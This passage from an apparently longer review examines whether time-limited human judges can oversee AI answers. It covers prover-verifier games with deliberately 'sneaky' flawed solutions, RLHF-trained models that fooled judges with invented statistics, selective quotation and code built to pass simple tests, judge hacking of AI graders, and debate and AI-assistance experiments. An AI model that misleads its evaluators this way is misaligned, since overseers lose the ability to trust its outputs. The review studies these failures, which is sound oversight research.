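To make the solutions readable again, the researchers added a verifier, a much smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. Its pretraining used about a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the solver. In each round of training, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The researchers then randomly instructed the solver to write either a helpful solution or a "sneaky" one with a subtle flaw.

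Its reward depended on V′, the verifier's score minus the average score for solutions to the same problem:

- V′ if the score was above average and the solution matched the instruction, meaning that it was correct when the solver had to be helpful or wrong when it had to be sneaky
- −V′ if the score was above average but the solution did not match the instruction
- −1 if the score was not above average

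In the next round, the researchers retrained the verifier from scratch on a mixture that included the latest sneaky solutions, so earlier tricks stopped working. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting all of the solver's correct solutions and rejecting every wrong solution.

Human judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful solutions from round to round. By the end they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's. The model also became much better at maths, but it improved only about half as much as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

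When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the solver's compute, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the solver didn't get harder to fool, and the solutions became hard to read. The researchers were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check, and the experiment doesn't show why. It also covered only simple problems with known answers.

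Later work has tried to make answers easier to check without lowering accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. This made the solutions more readable without lowering accuracy, but the researchers left tests with people for future work. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) supports the original finding, since training for correctness alone produced the least readable reasoning of the methods compared. However, readability fell by only about two points, on scores above 90, and an AI model did the rating.

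#### Fewer and subtler errors

Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge the sneaky solutions. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes. One gave 45 + 90 as 110, three hours as 150 minutes, and 150 − 110 as 33. A later one, about the cost of paint, had a single mistake in the middle, where it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the characters bought four gallons instead of three. GPT-4 rated each piece of the solutions, and over the rounds the average rating rose while the rating of the worst piece stayed very low.

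Judges did worse on the sneaky solutions from later rounds, as the search model would predict for solutions with fewer faults. The judges' accuracy stayed fairly high throughout.

The researchers call this pilot potentially flawed. It had only ten judges, who got a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline or practice could have hidden a larger one. The pilot also tested solutions from a model rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right, which is the setup closest to ordinary training on approval. Judges were not significantly better at judging these solutions after several rounds, even though the verifier had mostly become harder to fool.

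### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards that resembled human approval, then compared how people judged answers from before and after the training. In the reading task, 35 judges had three minutes for each QuALITY question and could see the story and the model's argument. In the programming task, ten judges had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

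The researchers used a different reward in each of three experiments. One reading experiment used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions. The other used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two replies. In the programming experiment, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests that came with each problem, because judges in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between judges.

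| Task and reward | Errors before training | Errors after | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, judges ended up doing worse than chance. The false-acceptance rates count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates being compared cover the same questions. They are based on about 100 wrong answers from each version of the model. With one verdict per answer, the margin of error for a change is roughly 13 percentage points, which is smaller than the increases of 18 to 24 points.

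Approvals rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points in the three experiments, in the order of the table, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Approving a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one are both errors, but the first raises approvals and the second lowers them, so these figures show which error became more common. If correctness had not changed at all, judges would have approved 14 more wrong programs out of every 100 and rejected no more correct ones. With the general reward model, they would have approved about 8 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected one fewer correct answer. Only the remaining experiment shows a clear rise in both errors, with about 11 more false acceptances and 5 more false rejections per 100 answers.

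Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results. Judges used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on programs after the training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten program judges and more than 70% of the reading judges made more errors on the trained model's answers.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge a smaller sample of the answers. Correctness improved and false acceptances rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the larger rise, rather than training in general. But in the reading experiment the explanations were unconvincing, and many judges chose "unsure", which the researchers scored as a rejection. This scoring lowers the false-acceptance rate even when judges find no error in a wrong answer.

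#### How wrong answers got through

The judges' comments help explain why they approved more wrong answers. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical before training and more convincing afterwards. On a question about open-access publishing, the judge accepted the wrong answer because the trained model supported it with made-up statistics. The trained model also quoted real passages selectively, which could mislead even a judge who looked them up in the story.

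Training also made the model's arguments more consistent. The untrained model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which judges noticed. After training, it usually kept to one side, and its logical mistakes were harder to see. In one argument, each step seemed to follow from the previous one, but the last was a causal fallacy.

The trained model's programs often passed all three to five tests a judge wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. In one case the judge caught only the untrained model's program as wrong, though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's own tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so judges relied more on testing and less on reading. These programs also contained fewer of the mistakes judges looked for first, such as reading past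 the end of a list.

In both tasks, training mostly removed the errors that judges could catch quickly and left those that took longer to check. A developer who saw approval rise would probably have thought the model was improving.

### Stories the model could not read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found that the reading model could rarely have worked out the right answer during training. The software had cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions.

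The reward model had even less information. It saw the question, the two options and the argument but not the story, as Wen and colleagues' list of training inputs also shows. A reward model that can't check an answer against the story can only reward an argument for sounding right, and a model that can't read the story can earn little extra reward by trying to be right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

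They then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup. Training on a reward model's approval therefore improved the model's accuracy once it was able to answer correctly.

The critics write that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, but their own further test doesn't support this. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little and stayed close to chance, yet its accuracy no longer fell. Something else, perhaps the newer model or the reasoning step, had therefore also made a difference. The test also doesn't show whether people would have found the model's wrong answers more convincing,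 because arguments can become more persuasive while accuracy stays flat.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. They found problems in the programming experiment, where the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit could encourage dense code, which may partly explain why the trained programs were hard to read.

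#### The reply

The first author said that leaving out the story was deliberate, since judges in an earlier study of AI debate hadn't been able to read the whole story either. In this view, real judges can't check a long text for every answer, so a reward model without the text is a reasonable imitation of them. The researchers added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

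The defence is partly reasonable. A judge with 45 seconds can read very little of a typical QuALITY story, so a reward based on that judge's verdicts depends heavily on how an answer sounds. But even a hurried judge can search the story to check whether it contains a quotation, and the judges in the debate study also had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The reward model had no such help, so it was easier to fool than the people it was supposed to imitate.

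A time limit on judges doesn't justify cutting the stories for the model that had to answer the questions, and a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid cutting them. The original paper mentioned neither restriction and presented the training as standard practice.

### What survives the critique

Judges had the full stories and three minutes, and they approved many more of the trained model's wrong answers than of the untrained model's. These measurements are sound despite a flaw in the training code. The study is therefore good evidence that some wrong answers can get past judges under these limits far more often than others, and that automated training can produce them without anyone asking for deception.

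The reading result is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF would produce such answers on reading questions. The programming result is stronger evidence, because the researchers chose the reward to imitate how judges test programs, and the model learned to pass the judges' tests. The cut-off problem descriptions may still have enlarged the effect.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and experiments with other setups support the idea. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF greatly increased the share of a model's replies that evaluators gave the top rating, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

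Judges can be fooled even when they have all the information they need to check an answer. The clearest evidence comes from maths problems. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), researchers trained small models to satisfy AI judges. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the weaker ones accepted between 76% and 99%. The strongest judge accepted one solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. One of the small models improved by about five points when the researchers rewarded it for correct answers, but rewarding it for the judges' approval brought no such gain. However, these judges were AI models with no time limit, so the rates are weak evidence of how often hurried people would be fooled.

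None of these experiments trained a model on judgments that people made under the time limit the researchers later tested. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded correctness and the approval of a small model. In Wen and colleagues' first reading experiment, the reward model was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and their programming experiment used no reward model. Their general reward model comes closest because it was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors there may spend only a minute or so on a vote, though they have no time limit.

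### How much more time would have helped

Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues varied the time limit, so their results don't show how many more errors judges would have caught with more time. No later study seems to have varied the time limit for answers trained to win approval either.

The closest study is *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026). Nearly 400 people had either enough time or too little, and could use a language model throughout, early, late or not at all. More time made people better at judging each document's relevance, trustworthiness and position. But among people with enough time, those who could use the model throughout scored 34% on trustworthiness, against 44% for those without it. The participants judged documents, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have judged the model's own answers.

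Wen and colleagues' false-acceptance rates fit explanations that make quite different predictions about extra time. Suppose judges are always right about the answers they check, and approve some fixed share of the wrong answers they don't check. Training may have made unchecked answers more persuasive, or it may have made answers slower to check. The table shows one version of each explanation, chosen to match the rise from 41% to 65%. Both versions assume that judges check the same share of the remaining answers in the next three minutes as they did of all answers in the first three.

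| What training changed | Wrong answers checked in three minutes, before and after training | Unchecked wrong answers approved, before and after training | False acceptances after training, three minutes | False acceptances after training, six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More persuasive answers | 30%, 30% | 59%, 93% | 65% | 46% |
| Slower to check | 41%, 7% | 70%, 70% | 65% | 61% |

Doubling the time limit would help a great deal if training made answers slower to check, but hardly at all if it made them more persuasive. The judges' comments contain signs of both, since they mention tangled code, which takes longer to check, and invented statistics, which make an answer more persuasive. Judges also used all their time on the reading questions and nearly all of it on the programs, so a longer limit would at least have given many of them a chance to check more.

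After this kind of training, a judge could need many more tests to catch the same share of faulty programs. If each simple test has a 50% chance of exposing a faulty program, three tests will catch 88% of such programs. If training cuts the chance to 20% per test, three tests will catch only 49%, and the judge would need ten to do as well as before. Even ten may not be enough, because a program trained to pass simple tests may pass every test the judge thinks to write.

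## Debate, critique and AI assistance for judges short of time

When giving judges more time is too expensive, a developer can try to help them use the time they have. Another person or an AI model can read the material and then answer the judge's questions, argue for one of the answers, or point out faults in it. This help raised accuracy a great deal in some experiments and not at all in others. One risk is that a judge who lacks the time to check an answer may also lack the time to check the help.

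### An assistant that has read the story

The judges who scored 48.6% in five minutes on four-option QuALITY questions had first answered 100 other questions with an AI model's help. Bowman and colleagues used a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The software gave the assistant the whole story, but the judge had to ask the question. When the five minutes ran out, the software submitted whichever option the judge had selected.

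| Who answered | Accuracy | k |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 48.6% | 0.31 |
| Four judges alone, weighted vote | 50.0% | 0.33 |
| Model alone | 59.2% | 0.46 |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 written-out attempts | 66.9% | 0.56 |
| One judge with the model | 76.8% | 0.69 |
| Four judges with the model, weighted vote | 86.0% | 0.81 |

Judges scored 28 points higher with the model's help than without it, and 10 points higher than the model's best result on its own. Practice can't explain the gain, because the judges did the assisted questions first, so any practice should have helped them more on the unassisted ones.

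The judges mainly used the assistant to find the right place in the story. They asked it a question, asked for a quotation that contained the answer, and searched the text for that quotation. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned something distinctive that they could search for, such as a radium gun. Once judges had confirmed a fact, they built it into the next question, for instance by asking why a character had missed a party instead of whether he had been there. Searching this way takes much less time than reading the story, because the judge only has to check the places the assistant suggests.

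Asking an AI assistant works less well when no single passage settles the question. Judges found it more likely to invent things or rely on weak hints when asked about a story's message than when asked about its facts. Another group, who used the assistant to answer exam questions without a time limit, often restarted the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer twice. The story judges almost never did this, perhaps because they didn't have time.

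Their average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their real accuracy. The panel of four was far too confident, though. Its weighted vote multiplied the probabilities that the judges gave each option, and on 89 of the 100 questions it reached the highest possible confidence, 99%. It was right on 88% of those, so it made about 11 of its 14 mistakes at 99% confidence. The panel can also take a lot of time, because four judges with five minutes each can spend a total of 20 minutes on a question, long enough for one person to read a 5,000-word story.

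The assistant dates from 2022, and its solo score is now out of date. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that a language model with access to the full text chose correctly between two options on 92.5% of hard QuALITY questions. That is a k of 0.85, so a judge who copied its answers would probably have done better than the panel of four. With an assistant that good, the main question is whether a hurried judge can spot its few mistakes without overruling its correct answers. No published experiment seems to have tested this by repeating the five-minute design with a newer assistant.

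### Debate when judges can search the text

In a debate, two debaters argue for different answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them. In the 90-second experiment, arguments for both answers added nothing to what judges got from excerpts, but the writers hadn't responded to each other. Parrish and colleagues therefore hired ten professional writers to add a second round, in which each wrote a critique of an existing argument and backed it with new excerpts. One writer had argued that the masters of an alien ship were probably bounty hunters, and the critic replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

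The researchers based the time limit on a pilot with 32 judges. The better half of them took a median of 73 seconds over the first arguments, 56 seconds over the critiques and 117 seconds once they could see the story. Three quarters of them finished the first arguments within 101 seconds and the story within 195 seconds. The researchers added these two times and allowed five minutes for each verdict, so most judges probably had time to spare.

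The 16 better judges went on to the main experiment, where they could always search the story and see excerpts for both answers. They gave one verdict after the first round and another after the second, and they could decline to answer. Under the first pay rule, declining paid off unless a judge was at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

| Pay rule and round | Right, excerpts only | Wrong, excerpts only | Right, with arguments | Wrong, with arguments |
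|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline below 60% sure, first round | 74.8% | 17.1% | 72.8% | 20.4% |
| Decline below 60% sure, second round | 74.8% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 20.7% |
| Decline below 75% sure, first round | 63.3% | 13.7% | 60.6% | 13.3% |
| Decline below 75% sure, second round | 66.7% | 13.7% | 64.7% | 13.3% |

Neither the arguments nor the critiques made a significant difference. If anything, arguments made judges slightly worse under the looser rule. Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason, because two raters scored a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. They rated the arguments for correct answers only somewhat higher than those for wrong ones.

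Among judges who had only excerpts, the stricter pay rule removed about 3 wrong verdicts per 100 in the first round, but it also removed 11 or 12 right ones.

### Debate when judges see only quotations

Debate did help in two later experiments with QuALITY stories, in which judges couldn't read the story at all. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. After every round, the judge could ask questions or end the debate.

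Judges had no deadline, but each extra round cost them points. Their score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who is undecided between the two answers and stops immediately scores −1. The price of continuing was low. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure should pay for another round if it is expected to raise that to about 91.5%.

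The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultancies were longer, averaging 4.0 rounds against 2.7 for debates, and revealed more of the story, 5.8% against 3.5%, but the extra quotation didn't make up for the lack of an opponent. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time.

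Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models. One model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, so a transcript had at most 900 words. The 21 judges, who had all passed a test phase, were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two options scored 60%.

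In tests with AI judges, selecting more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but selecting more persuasive consultants, which argue without an opponent, made them less accurate. Selecting consultants for persuasiveness has much the same effect as training answers to win approval. The models in these tests had all been trained to be honest, so they may not show how a deliberately deceptive model would argue.

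### Why debate helped in one setting and not the other

| | Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge could read | Full story, excerpts and arguments | Arguments and quotations | Arguments and quotations |
| Limit on judging | 5 minutes per verdict | Small penalty per extra round | 900 words |
| Debaters | Professional writers | Mostly university debaters | AI models selected for persuasiveness |
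| Rounds | 2 | As many as the judge wanted | 3 |
| Comparison | Same material without arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time | One adviser, wrong half the time |
| Accuracy with debate, and without | 72%, 75% | 84%, 74% | 88%, 78% |

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their result differed. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect a reply to a false claim. Judges could question the debaters. Judges also had no story to skim, so they depended on the debate. Khan and colleagues' results make the first two reasons less likely, because their debates always stopped after three rounds and judges who could ask questions did no better than judges who read a finished transcript.

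That leaves the judge's access to the text as the most likely explanation. A judge who knows nothing about a story learns a lot from a few well-chosen quotations, but one who already has the story, a search function and excerpts for both answers learns less from an argument, and can lose time or be misled by reading it.

In the two experiments where debate helped, it beat a lone adviser who lied half the time. Neither experiment included human judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, which is the condition that debate failed to beat in the other design. Much of the benefit could therefore come from having two opponents choose the evidence, and little from their arguments about it.

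The debaters' skill also seems to matter. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 without the extra selection step, judges were right about as often in debates (78%) as in consultancies (80%). The model repeated quotations it had already given and seldom answered its opponent's points. The choice of questions may also have affected the results, because both successful experiments kept only questions on which every careful reader had agreed.

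Time probably doesn't explain the difference, but the successful debates are limited evidence about hurried judging, because Khan and colleagues' judges spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 verdicts, an average of at least nine minutes each. Debate does shorten the work, since reading a 900-word transcript takes under four minutes at normal speed and reading the story takes about 20. But a judge with 90 seconds could read only about 375 words, enough to cover the opening arguments, which take up to 300 words, and barely reach the first replies.

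Some judges stopped too early even without a deadline. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 24 debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In a quarter of them, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument for the right answer, and in 46%, the debater defending the right answer failed to use important evidence. Some debates had more than one of these faults. A tight time limit would probably make the first two more common.

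Debate could still help to decide which verdicts need more time. Judges in Khan and colleagues' study reported their confidence, and after finished debates, the verdicts with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. Someone with the full text could judge the remaining 35%.

### Following wrong advice in a hurry

Most AI help is simpler than a debate. The model recommends an answer, perhaps with a reason, and the person accepts or rejects it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested this with logic puzzles in which people used a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a working but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. An inferior medicine earned half a point, so someone who copied every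 recommendation would score 70%.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half of them saw a timer that gave them 60 seconds per puzzle, although they could overrun. Some got the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle, while others had to answer before they saw it. The last two columns show how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or inferior.

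| Help | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Bad advice followed, no timer | Bad advice followed, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

The timer lowered people's accuracy by 15 points when they worked alone and by only 3 when they had advice. However, hurried people with advice scored only 4 to 6 points higher than they would have by copying it. They also followed bad advice much more often if they saw it first. This habit would lower accuracy much more on a task where the AI was wrong more often.

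In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found that answering before seeing advice mainly helped people who often followed bad advice. On hard puzzles under the timer, these people scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. People who followed bad advice less often were about as accurate either way, and faster when the advice came first.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people worked through alternating blocks with and without the timer. The rise in following bad advice, from 51% to 56%, was small enough to be chance. People who had worked against the timer kept up much of that pace in later blocks without it. A judge who has just finished a hurried batch may also hurry through the next one.

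Time pressure can also make people ignore advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to look at a problem from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the time spent looking at the problem first depended on the task. People seem to need time to change an answer they have already chosen, or to find a reason to reject advice they saw first.

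#### Experts who change a correct answer

Experts are affected too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to do it again two weeks later with an AI model's estimates on the screen. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test.

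The AI's estimates improved performance overall and reduced the effect of the time limit. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer when shown a wrong AI estimate. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made these errors larger.

The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the advice. The usual formula is

w = (F − I)/(A − I)

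where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has w = 0.5, and has crossed the 25% line. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's number counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, and for more under the time limit than without it. Some of the reversals may have nothing to do with the AI, however. An expert who estimates the same image twice will sometimes land on different sides of 25%, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often.

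#### When the assistant finds nothing wrong

An assistant that only points out faults can mislead a judge by missing one. Suppose a judge working alone catches 50% of wrong answers within the time limit, and always recognises a real fault when the assistant points to it. If the assistant finds the fault in 80% of wrong answers and the judge still catches half of the rest, together they catch 90%. If the judge assumes that any answer the assistant doesn't criticise is right, and stops searching, they catch 80%. If the assistant finds only 40%, these figures fall to 70% and 40%, so the judge who stops searching does worse than one with no assistant.

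### Help at the start or at the end

When help arrives also matters, and the best moment depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, 393 people read seven documents about a company that had contaminated a town's water, then wrote an essay on whether the town should accept its settlement offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that had all the documents, either for the first third of the time, the last third, or throughout.

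The essay score counted valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy the documents were, with deductions for errors. An AI model marked the essays, and a researcher checked its marking for 100 participants. The recall score was the number of documents, out of seven, whose main point participants could remember afterwards.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
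|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end. They also did better than people who never had it, but that difference could have been due to chance. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. None of the differences in essay scores at 30 minutes was significant by itself, but the change in pattern between the two time limits was.

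Among people who began with the chatbot, those given 30 minutes put forward hardly any more arguments of their own than those given 10, while people who began by themselves put forward about two more each with the extra time. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late also wrote more balanced essays than those who never had it, partly because some who had argued only against the offer used the chatbot to add points in favour of it.

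For a judge with very little time, this favours giving help at the start, as the alien puzzles do if speed matters most. But a chatbot that speeds up essay writing may not improve judgment. After 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start correctly rated the trustworthiness of about 28% of the documents, compared with 35% for people who had no chatbot, though the difference could be due to chance.
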